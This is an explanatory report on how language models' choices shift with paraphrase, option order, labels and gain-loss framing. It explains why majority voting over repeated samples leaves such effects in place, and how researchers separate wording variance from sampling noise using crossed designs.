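# Aggregating language-model answers across paraphrases, option orderings and framings

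## What does it mean for a model's answer to depend on how the question is put?

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. People now use such models to make or advise on choices between treatments, job candidates or drafts of an essay. But a model's choice often changes when somebody rewords the question, reorders the options or describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Researchers have responded by asking a question in several ways and pooling the answers, and by training models to give the same answer to every version. Both approaches need an account of when two prompts ask the same question. Decision theory has one, and psychologists used it to study people long before language models could answer questions.

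### From a prompt to an answer

A model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every candidate token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model can usually choose. Suppose a prompt asks for the letter A or B, and at T = 1 the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.30. Lowering T to 0.5 changes these to about 0.84 and 0.16, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.60 and 0.40. As T approaches zero, the model picks A almost every time. For a one-letter answer, temperature therefore affects how much the replies to a prompt vary, but not which letter is most likely.

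A model's answer to a prompt is therefore a distribution, and a single reply is one draw from it. Repeated sampling means drawing several replies to the same prompt. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, a study of risky choices by 20 models, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) sent each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1 and found that using fifty draws instead changed the results little. The random variation among such draws is sampling noise, and a majority vote removes most of it. If the model answers A with probability 0.70, a vote over a hundred or so draws almost always returns A. The vote cannot remove the effect of the wording, because every draw comes from the same wording.

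When each draw contains written-out reasoning and the vote counts only the final answers, the procedure is called self-consistency. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of optimising models for "self-consistency", uses the word more broadly to include giving the same output when someone rephrases a request without changing its meaning. A model can be very self-consistent in the voting sense and still give very different outputs when a request is rephrased. This report uses the term only in the voting sense.

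### One question, several versions

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave the models a choice roughly like this one. An outbreak threatens a community of 600, and the model must pick one of two programmes. The safe programme saves 200 people for certain. The risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody.

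A *version* of the question is one specific way of putting this choice, including its wording, option order, labels, framing and surrounding task. A *panel* is a set of versions, each with a weight. The table gives one example of each kind of change.

| Change | What the model might receive | What a reader could infer from the change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "An epidemic endangers 600 residents. Pick a programme", then the same two programmes | Nothing, if the rewording is faithful |
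| Order | The risky programme first, the safe one second | Very little, though some writers do put their favourite first |
| Labels | "1" and "2" in place of "A" and "B" | Nothing |
| Framing | 400 people die for certain, or a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do | Perhaps what the writer regards as normal, or as important |
| Task context | "Write an editorial on the outbreak and state which programme the city should adopt" | Who will read the answer, and for what purpose |

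Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, define a decision problem by the available acts, their possible outcomes and the probabilities that connect the acts to the outcomes. A faithful paraphrase changes none of these, and neither does reordering or relabelling the options. If a model's distribution of choices shifts anyway, the cause lies outside the decision problem.

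Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears in the prompt, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter or name. Swapping the contents of A and B cannot distinguish the two, because each option gets a new position and a new letter at once. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) separates an option's label from its content. One of its variants changes the labels from numbers to letters, and another reverses the order of the contents while the labels still run upward from 1. Changes of label and order had the larger effects. In most cases, reversing the contents also reversed the direction in which a model's agreement score moved with the mix of opinion texts in its training. Researchers who each used a different order could therefore have drawn opposite conclusions about what the training did.

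Framing is harder to classify. "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome only if everyone the programme fails to save dies, and Chandramouli and Gernand concede that their two outbreak versions may not be exact complements. In their introduction, the outbreak will *affect* 600 people, which leaves some doubt about the fate of the other 400 in the gain version. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 report, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, has a pair that is clearly equivalent. In one version, 90 of 100 people who have surgery live through the post-operative period; in the other, 10 of the 100 die during it.

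Even an exact complement can convey extra information. Minced beef that is 75% lean is 25% fat, but people rate it more favourably when it is described as "lean". The usual explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, in which a listener takes "75% lean" to imply that minced beef is usually less lean than this, and reasonably thinks better of the product. Leong (2017) describes the same idea as information leakage, in which the speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions is itself evidence. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore also require two frames to be *information equivalent*, meaning that nobody can infer anything relevant to the choice from which frame the speaker picked. If the frames don't meet this condition, answering them differently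 doesn't prove irrationality.

When an experimenter assigns frames mechanically, the choice of frame carries no information. But the model receives only the prompt, and most of the text it learned from came from people who chose their words for a reason, so it may respond to the frame as a hint. That response might be sensible in conversation and still distort a measurement.

Task context conveys information more explicitly. An editorial and a school essay have different readers, so what belongs in one may not belong in the other. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models compare countries while writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay, and found that changing the context shifted the answers far more than rewording the instructions did. Such a shift is a fault if the task gives no reason for it.

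Some changes go further and replace the question. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it answered yes. In a driving scenario, its answer was to swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians, but not into two people. Gu et al. count the refusal to hit two people as a deviation from the stated principle, and in their abstract they attribute such deviations to minor changes in prompt format. That seems wrong for this case. A second victim changes the outcome, so the two scenarios are different decision problems, and a model may answer them differently without being inconsistent.

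### Description invariance

The relevant requirement is description invariance, which the economist Kenneth Arrow called extensionality. Tversky and Kahneman stated it in 1986 as "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference". They list it with three other assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, and regard it as the one that everybody accepts. Theorists have given up some of the others to fit real behaviour, but invariance is so basic that most models of choice assume it without stating it. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper compares it to judging which of two mountains is taller, where moving to another viewpoint should not reverse the judgement.

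People still violate it. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman told students that an unusual disease was expected to kill 600 people, and offered two programmes. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third probability of saving all 600 and a two-thirds probability of saving none. 72% chose A and 28% chose B. A second group, of 155, read the same story, but with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

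Programmes A and C are the same, as are B and D, and the expected number of survivors is 200 under all four. Yet support for the sure option fell by 50 percentage points between the two versions. This shows that the distribution of choices depends on the description. It does not show that any individual changed their mind, because different people answered each version. For a language model, the question is likewise whether the distribution of answers depends on the description.

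Let p(a | v) be the probability that the model chooses programme a when it receives version v, where a is the programme itself and not its letter. The model is invariant over a stated set of versions if p(a | v) = p(a | v′) for every a and every pair v, v′ in the set. A looser standard requires only that the same programme be the most probable under every version. With two programmes, a drop in the leading programme's probability from 52% to 48% violates this standard, but a much larger drop from 95% to 60% does not.

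The models Chandramouli and Gernand tested fail by either one. Across four scenarios, each in both a gain and a loss wording, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 38% under loss wording. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 84% and 5%. The six models' gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points, always in the same direction as in people. The experimenters randomised the position of the safe option, so position bias is not a good explanation. The size of the gap also varied across the original wording and two paraphrases, by between 7 and 50 points depending on the model. However, all the models answered directly, with no reasoning step, and none of them is recent.

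Reasoning may help, though the evidence conflicts. Ge and colleagues found that models trained to reason were barely affected by the order of the options or by whether the outcomes were gains or losses, while conversational models were sensitive to both. But their gain-loss test seems to measure something other than description invariance, because its formula gives full marks to a model that *reverses* its choice between the gain and loss conditions. Reversing is correct if the sums won become sums lost, since the gamble with the larger expected gain then has the larger expected loss, but the two conditions are then different decision problems rather than two descriptions of the same one.

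*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared models' recommendations when the same facts were worded differently, for instance as an 80% chance of success or a 20% chance of not succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is among Ge and colleagues' reasoning models, changed its recommendation in about 33% of cases. The rate across all seven models was 32.4%. Almost all of these changes were to or from the answer "uncertain", and models switched between yes and no in only 0.63% of cases. A test that forced a yes or a no might have produced quite different results.

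Sometimes the way a question is put has little effect on the answer. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gave medical cases to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that surface paraphrases of the values at stake changed the decision in fewer than 9% of trials. This was statistically indistinguishable from the 3% rate at which decisions changed when the prompt stayed the same. How much an answer depends on the way the question is put varies with the model and the kind of change, and a model whose answers are stable under paraphrase may still answer differently when the frame changes.

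### The model and the system around it

A model takes one prompt and produces one distribution, but people often use a system, which is a model plus ordinary software that can rewrite the user's question, send several prompts and combine the replies. A system can be more consistent than the model inside it.

GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time with one wording and 38% with the other. A system could answer any of these questions by putting both the gain and the loss wording to the model many times each and averaging the results. It would get 69% for the safe option whichever wording the user typed. The user's choice of frame would then have no influence on the result, even though the model would be as sensitive to framing as before.

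This works only if the system uses the same panel for either wording the user might choose. If it builds the panel by paraphrasing the user's question, it will turn a question about deaths into five questions about deaths, and the average will stay near 38%.

A system can also gain consistency without pooling, by standardizing the question. Tversky and Kahneman observed in 1986 that invariance would hold if people converted every formulation of a problem into a standard form (a canonical representation) before evaluating it, but that people do not do this spontaneously. Software can do the conversion for a model. In a test with three models, Zhang and colleagues had the prompt state both complementary probabilities before the question, whichever one the user had supplied. Recommendations then differed between the gain and loss versions in 6.68% of cases, down from 34.20%. The rate probably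 could not fall much further, since replies to one unaltered conversational prompt disagreed with each other 7.12% of the time. Telling the models to work from the underlying probabilities reduced the rate only to 22.83%.

Zhang and colleagues add that stable advice can still be bad advice, which applies even more strongly to pooling. A system that always picks the safe programme is perfectly invariant, and so is one that always picks the programme with the shorter name. The averaged figure of 69% also depends on which wordings were included in the panel. With three gain wordings for every loss wording, the same model with the same sensitivities would have averaged 84.5%. Pooling has replaced dependence on the user's wording with dependence on the designer's selection of wordings, and it is an open question whether it can make a system's choices independent of both.

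## Why does voting over repeated answers to one prompt leave framing effects in place?

Self-consistency, which takes the most common answer from several reasoned replies to one prompt, became popular because it works well on arithmetic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

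The gain from voting depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Correct solutions to an arithmetic problem all reach the same number, while mistakes at different steps tend to produce different numbers. A correct answer that appears in only 30% of replies can still win the vote if the other 70% are scattered over many wrong answers. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) gives the same explanation, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes the 17.9-point gain on GSM8K to errors that are only weakly correlated between samples. But a vote selects the most common answer, which may be common because it is correct or because the wording of the prompt favours it.

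### What the vote converges to

Given version v of a question, the model's replies are independent draws from its answer distribution, p(a | v). By the law of large numbers, the share of replies that give answer a approaches p(a | v) as the number of replies, n, grows. The vote therefore converges to the answer with the highest probability under v.

It usually gets there quickly. Let Δ be the gap in probability between the leading answer and the runner-up, and let k be the number of possible answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, gives

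P(the vote returns some other answer) ≤ (k − 1) · exp(−nΔ² / 2)

The framing affects this bound only through Δ, which it changes before any votes are counted. More replies make the vote a more reliable guide to the probabilities under v, but they give no information about the probabilities under any other version. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit the modal ceiling. Voting cannot be right on more problems than the model's most common answer is, and on the other problems, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

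Voting hides a framing effect when the same answer leads under both wordings, and magnifies it when the leading answer changes. Suppose a model picks the safe programme 95% of the time under gain wording and 60% under loss wording. Single replies to the two versions will disagree 41% of the time, but majority votes over 101 replies to each will disagree only about 2% of the time, because the safe programme leads under both. If the rates are instead 52% and 48%, single replies will disagree about half the time, almost entirely by chance, while votes over several thousand replies will disagree nearly always.

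### A judge that favours the first option

Developers often use a model as a judge, which reads two answers to a question and picks the better one. Imagine a judge with no view at all about the content, which picks whichever answer comes first with probability 0.7. A vote of 25 goes to the first answer if it gets at least 13 of them:

Σ (from j = 13 to 25) C(25, j) · 0.7ʲ · 0.3²⁵⁻ʲ ≈ 0.98

The answer favored by the order wins 84% of the time with 5 votes and 92% with 11. With 25 votes, if somebody swaps the answers, the other one wins about 98% of the time. Single replies in the two orders pick the same answer 42% of the time, whereas majority votes of 25 do so only about 3% of the time. Voting turns a tendency into near certainty, so a developer who always uses the same order will see a stable verdict and may well mistake it for a reliable one.

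Averaging preserves the bias rather than exaggerating it as voting does, because the average share of replies for the first answer stays near 70% however many replies there are.

Voting can do just as much harm when the judge has a real preference. Suppose it picks answer X 90% of the time when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. Averaged over the two orders, it favours X by 65% to 35%. When X comes second, a single reply picks X 40% of the time, but a majority of 25 replies picks X only about 15% of the time. In that order, a single reply is more likely than the vote to match the judge's overall preference.

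Some real judges favor one position more strongly than the imaginary one. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders. It counts 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons as biased, meaning that the verdict was not a tie and did not stay with the same summary after the swap. In 794 of these, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in one it chose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased comparisons and only a weak preference for one position.

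Voting averages out a judge's random variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models each judge 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their question, and 11 votes were enough to match the 50-vote verdict with 95% probability. Some of this variation may come from answer order rather than chance, since Yagubyan randomised the order in each trial. In a separate test on ten of the questions, with 20 trials per prompt, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The test is small, and close votes can change by chance, but the result is what one would expect if each majority settles on the answer that its prompt's wording favours.

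### Three parts of an error

Averages are easier to analyse than votes. Score a reply as 1 if it picks the safe programme and 0 otherwise, and write the i-th reply to version v as

yᵥᵢ = t + s + dᵥ + εᵥᵢ

The target t is the share of safe choices the system should produce. The *shared bias* s is the error common to every version in the panel. The *version-specific bias* dᵥ is the difference between version v's average and the panel's average, so the dᵥ, suitably weighted, add up to zero. The *sampling noise* εᵥᵢ averages zero over repeated replies. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same model for the actions of robots that follow written instructions, with one bias for each instruction plus noise. Splitting their bias into s and dᵥ gives the equation above.

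In the outbreak-style questions, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time in one version and 38% in the other. The average is 69%, so the version-specific biases are +31 and −31 points. The shared bias is 69% minus t. When a choice has no agreed correct answer, t is unknown, and so are the size and direction of the shared bias.

If σ² is the variance of the noise, and is the same for every version, the expected squared error of an average over n replies to one version is

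(s + dᵥ)² + σ² / n

For m versions chosen at random from a large, equally weighted panel, with n replies to each, it becomes

s² + τ² / m + σ² / (mn)

where τ² is the variance of dᵥ across the panel. If the system uses every version in the panel, the middle term vanishes, because the version-specific biases cancel.

| What the system averages | Shared bias | Version-specific bias | Sampling noise (variance) |
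|---|---|---|---|
| n replies to one version | Unchanged | Unchanged | Divided by n |
| One reply to each of m versions chosen at random | Unchanged | Expected square divided by m | Divided by m |
| n replies to each of the m versions in the whole panel | Unchanged | Cancels | Divided by mn |

Repeated sampling cannot separate s from dᵥ, because every reply contains their sum. Some of the literature gives that sum a confusingly similar name. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) uses "shared bias" for whatever makes a model's samples agree on the same wrong answer, which may include the effect of one particular prompt.

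Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, has evidence on both kinds of bias. Participants in a graduate computing course wrote their own prompts for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, and drew 50 samples for each question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, everyone who tried the question got strong agreement but few correct samples, even though their prompts differed. Rewording evidently does little for such errors, though usually only two or three people tried each question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that when Ding shuffled the options in a separate check, majority accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.29, so part of the agreement had been on an option's position rather than its content.

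### Exchangeable replies

Replies to a single prompt are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them doesn't change the probability of the sequence. Replies to different versions of the prompt aren't exchangeable, because if you know that the second reply came from the gain wording and the third from the loss wording, you should have different expectations for each.

Li and colleagues use this distinction to explain why the two kinds of pooling carry different risks. Averaging exchangeable replies can only reduce squared error, because it shrinks the noise and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging over versions can increase the total error if the original wording was unusually good and the added wordings are worse, as happened with one of their robot controllers.

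Exchangeable replies need not be independent, however, and this explains why a long run of them can contain so little information. De Finetti's theorem concerns exchangeable yes-or-no sequences that could go on for ever. Such a sequence behaves as though somebody first drew a hidden rate θ and then tossed a coin with that rate for each reply. Bay and Yearick combine this with a correction from survey statistics. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households, and n correlated replies are similarly worth only

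n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ = Var(θ) / (q(1 − q))

independent ones. Here q is the average of θ, and ρ is the correlation between any two replies. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ and goes no higher.

Bay and Yearick let θ vary with the difficulty of the problem, but it can also vary with the version of a question. The judge described earlier picks the first answer 70% of the time. If someone chooses the order by tossing a coin once and then keeps it, the judge picks X at a rate of either 0.7 or 0.3, so q = 0.5, Var(θ) = 0.04 and ρ = 0.16. In that case, 25 replies in the chosen order give about as much evidence of the judge's preference across both orders as five replies that each have their own randomly chosen order. A million replies in the chosen order give as much evidence as just over six.

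This correlation is consistent with the earlier claim that replies are independent given the prompt. Once we know the order, one reply does not help us predict the next. The correlation arises when we use replies to one version of the prompt to learn about the question in general.

### Repeats of one frame against a change of frame

Zhang and colleagues measured both kinds of variation in the same experiment. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conversational versions of 32 decisions, each with four possible probabilities of success. The decisions came from a larger set that includes questions such as whether to put $8,000 of one's $20,000 savings into a friend's start-up. Each model answered every gain version and every loss version three times at temperature 0. The researchers compared the three replies within each frame with one another, and every gain reply with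 every loss reply.

Replies to different frames disagreed in 34.32% of comparisons, against 7.12% for replies to the same frame. Because replies to the same frame varied so little, a vote among them would nearly always return the same recommendation as a single reply, and most of the disagreement between frames would remain. At a higher temperature, repeated replies would probably have varied more, bringing the two figures closer together. A vote would have removed much of that added variation but left the difference between frames.

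The direction of the changes also suggests bias rather than noise. In the full benchmark of seven models, the recommendation changed between frames in 2,153 cases. In 1,301 of these it went from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". So at least 92% of the changes made the advice less favourable under the loss wording, whereas random variation would have produced roughly as many changes in each direction.

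The size of the framing effect that remains after voting depends heavily on the model. In the three-model experiment, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation between frames in 56.5% of matched comparisons, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 14.1%.

### Long documents

In a long prompt, the position of the evidence can matter as much as the order of the options. In *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, Byerly and Khashabi (2026) tested whether self-consistency helps with such prompts. They ran eight models, from GPT-4o to Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets of long texts. The models wrote summaries in some tasks and answered questions about stories, scientific papers or sets of documents in others. For each task, they drew eight samples at a temperature of 1.0, pooled them, and compared the result with one reply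 from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

Pooling produced a statistically significant improvement in only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. For summaries, it lowered the ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, in 19 of 24 combinations, by up to 5 points, but a GPT-4o judge rated the pooled summaries significantly worse in only 5. For questions, results were significantly worse in 8 of 32 combinations and better in 3. By far the largest loss was Llama 3.1 8B's fall from 47.1 to 32.0 on questions about papers, which Byerly and Khashabi attribute to its poor grasp of the instructions. Larger models generally lost less.

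Only one of the seven datasets behind these results used a majority vote. It had multiple-choice questions, and voting significantly lowered accuracy for three of the eight models and significantly raised it for none. In most tasks, GPT-4o instead selected one of the eight samples as the best, because open-ended summaries rarely come out the same twice.

To find the cause, Byerly and Khashabi placed one relevant document among 10, 20 or 30 and changed only its position. Accuracy in answering the question was highest when the document came at the beginning or the end. When the task was to identify the relevant document, accuracy fell steadily as that document moved towards the end. With 30 documents and the relevant one last, none of the eight samples identified it in nearly 60% of cases, and voting cannot recover an answer that no sample contains. One question was who wrote the first declaration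 of human rights. The expected answer, Cyrus, was in the last document, but seven of the eight samples used the first, which was about the drafting of the Universal Declaration. Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 16 raised question-answering accuracy by less than one percentage point and lowered identification accuracy.

This is good evidence that position produces errors shared across samples. The evidence is weaker for Byerly and Khashabi's further claim that pooling *amplifies* position bias. In the identification task, pooling caused the largest loss, 20–25%, when the relevant document came early in a long prompt, where the models were most accurate without pooling. If pooling had strengthened a bias towards early documents, it should have helped there. Part of the loss may come from comparing samples at a temperature of 1.0 with a greedy reply, or from the judge's choice among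 the samples. The models also date from 2024, and the controlled prompts were at most about 10,000 tokens long.

### Could varied reasoning escape the frame?

A defender of self-consistency could reply that it samples whole chains of reasoning, which differ even when the prompt stays the same. Some chains might restate a loss as a gain, or consider the second answer before the first. With enough chains, perhaps the vote would no longer depend on how the prompt presented the question.

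Let z be a chain of reasoning. The probability of a final answer is

p(a | v) = Σ_z p(z | v) · p(a | z, v)

The version v appears in both factors because it affects which chains the model writes and may also affect the conclusion it draws from them. A vote over the final answers still converges on the answer with the largest p(a | v). If reasoning overcomes the frame in enough chains to change which answer that is, the result of the vote will improve, but the improvement comes from the reasoning, and a single reasoned reply will already show most of it.

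The reply also assumes that reasoning makes a model's mistakes more varied, and Althoubi found the opposite. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, using identical weights, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off while holding everything else fixed. He drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from two sizes of the model, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n of the answers are wrong, and nₐ of those are the particular wrong answer a, this chance is

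C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons across datasets and model sizes. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 0.650 to 0.771 for the smaller model. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model produced 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. Because accuracy differed so much between the two modes, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had made at least two errors. The result held in all nine cases with enough data.

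Reasoning also reduced by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct, which roughly offset the greater agreement among the remaining errors. Giving more weight to samples that looked more confident did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model after correction for multiple testing.

Results on a law school entrance exam fit this pattern. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that the strongest models' few errors on one official test were the same in all five samples, so voting could not correct them. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's answers and made none of its correct answers wrong. Weaker models gained more, as expected if they make more random errors.

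But neither study varied the framing, so they can't show whether reasoning weakens its effect. Zhang and colleagues' full benchmark did vary it. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, changed its recommendation between gain and loss wordings in 33.4% of cases. Qwen3-VL-235B, whose replies included a visible reasoning trace, had the lowest rate of the seven models, but that was still 21.6%. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

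Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning reduces position bias in judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges comparing two answers had fewer extreme disagreements between the two orders when they did not write out their reasoning first. When judges ranked a whole list, however, a method with an intermediate step showed the least position bias. Researchers have to test whether reasoning reduces a framing effect for each model and task. They need to change the version of the question to do this, since more reasoned replies to the original prompt would not reveal the difference.

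## How much disagreement comes from wording and how much from chance?

Suppose two model judges compare the same pair of answers, and each picks answer A half the time. The first picks at random under every wording of its prompt. The second always picks A under half the wordings and always picks B under the rest. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) use these two judges in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* to show why an average verdict can't reveal whether disagreement comes from wording or chance. Asking each judge once under each of twenty wordings gives roughly ten votes for A from both. Repeating a wording distinguishes them, because the first judge often changes its verdict and the second never does.

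### Crossing versions with repeats

To measure both sources of disagreement, researchers put every question to the model in every version, several times each. This is a *crossed design*. Score each reply 1 if it picks A and 0 otherwise, and let p_v be the probability of a 1 under version v, with average p̄ across the versions. The variance of a reply to a randomly chosen version then splits into two parts:

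p̄(1 − p̄) = Var(p_v) + average of p_v(1 − p_v)

The version variance, Var(p_v), is the τ² in the earlier error formula, and the rest of the total variance is the sampling variance, σ². Both judges in the example have a total variance of 0.25, which is all sampling variance for the coin-tossing judge and all version variance for the other.

Studies with several models or questions have more of these *variance components*. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 replies to each prompt. They divided the variance among the model, the prompt, the interaction between model and prompt, and random variation among replies. The interaction covers prompts that help some models more than others.

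Other researchers leave out part of the crossed design to save money. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered benchmark questions with typos, padding characters, extra text and paraphrases, but ran each altered question only once. Any random change in correctness therefore counts as an effect of the prompt, which is why they describe their prompt share as an upper bound. The overestimate may be modest. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that repeated greedy runs of the same wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases. Even at 4.9%, chance would account for only about 13% of the total variance for a model that is right 75% of the time.

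The design in Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, has a more serious gap. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. They asked each question ten times with one prompt to measure chance, and once with each of 30 prompts to measure wording. For the open-weight models, they ran the repeats at a temperature of 1 and the rewordings at 0, so the two figures describe each model under different settings, and temperature changes both kinds of variation. They queried GPT-4o at its default temperature throughout, so its spread across prompts also includes sampling noise.

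### Correcting for a small number of repeats

Even a fully crossed design overstates the effect of wording if there are few repeats. Imagine a model that picks A with probability 0.5 under every version, and a researcher who asks each version four times. Some versions will get one A and others three, purely by chance. The observed shares will have a variance of about 0.25/4 = 0.0625, although the wording has no effect at all. With M replies per version, the expected variance of the observed shares is

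τ² + σ²/M

The remedy is to estimate σ² from the disagreement among replies to the same version, then subtract σ²/M. This needs at least two replies per version.

Feng and colleagues reach the same correction by counting how often replies agree. An ordinary calculation of how concentrated a model's verdicts are compares each reply with every reply, including itself. A reply always agrees with itself, which inflates the result. Comparing each reply only with the others removes this error.

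They tested the correction on a set of prompts that had different names but identical text, so that the true effect of wording was zero. With two replies per prompt, the uncorrected estimate for a Qwen judge was 0.0406 and the corrected one was −0.0053. (An unbiased estimate of a quantity near zero will sometimes be slightly negative.)

The correction can also change which model looks more sensitive. On 50 items, with six prompts and four replies for each combination of prompt and answer order, the uncorrected estimates were 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Google's open-weight Gemma 3. After correction, they were 0.005 and 0.018. The reversal is well supported for those 50 items, but when Feng and colleagues accounted for uncertainty from the choice of items, the interval for the difference just included zero.

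### How large are the shares?

Benchmark designers often care more about an average score than about any one answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, therefore estimates how much each source adds to the variance of the average. His datasets include AILuminate, where model judges rate the safety of 141 responses, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from which he used 200 questions.

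| Study | Variance of what? | Share from wording | Share from chance | Largest other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messing, AILuminate | Average safety rating | Under 0.5%, plus 12.4% from wordings that affect judges differently | Under 0.5% | Choice of judge, 43.8% |
| Messing, MMLU | Average accuracy | 2.7% | About 0.2% at most | Differences between questions, 79.9% |
| Romanou and colleagues, open-weight models | Correctness of one answer | About half for most models | Included with wording | Difficulty of the question |
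| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | Correctness of one answer | Over 25% | Included with wording | Difficulty of the question |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | Originality of one reply | 36.4% | 10.6% | Choice of model, 40.9% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | Ideas in one reply | 4.2% | 33.7% | Choice of model, 51.3% |

Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to their changes to the prompt, which seems to conflict with Messing's figure. The two differ because Romanou and colleagues count every answer that changes between right and wrong, whereas changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. If a rewording makes three correct answers wrong and three wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same even though six answers have changed. Messing's figure is therefore more relevant to ranking models by their average scores, and Romanou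 and colleagues' figure is more relevant to relying on a single answer.

Romanou and colleagues also made harsher changes than Messing did. Their default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. Messing's four MMLU prompts kept the questions and answer format fixed, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks in the Romanou study, the worst word-level change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 6.5 percentage points, while the worst kind of paraphrase reduced it by less than 0.4. Much of Claude's prompt share therefore probably comes from damaged text. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost up to 5.7 points even under paraphrasing.

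The 36.4% for originality is a poor measure of the effect of rewording. Haase and colleagues found that four small variations on their baseline prompt, including a rephrasing and one with spelling errors, gave results similar to the baseline's. The differences came mostly from prompts that added instructions, such as one telling the model to avoid generic ideas and another describing it as the most creative person on the planet. These are different requests by the definition used here, so the figure measures how well instructions steer a model. None of the prompts specified a number of ideas, which may be why they had so little effect on how many the model produced.

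### Why do tasks and models differ?

Chance accounts for more of the variation on some tasks than on others. *p1* (2026), a paper on choosing good system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), uses subtraction to separate variation due to the system prompt from variation due to chance. It reports that on AIME, a mathematics competition, most of the variation came from the random generation of answers. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the system prompts were easier to tell apart. This may be because a long calculation can go wrong at many steps under any system prompt, while a system prompt directly affects how a model treats instructions.

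The main source of disagreement also differs between models given the same task. Random variation between calls made up 76.3% of the total disagreement for Feng and colleagues' Qwen judge and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the largest component was the order of the two candidate answers. Aggregating repeated calls would therefore remove much of the disagreement for the first two judges, but less for the other two.

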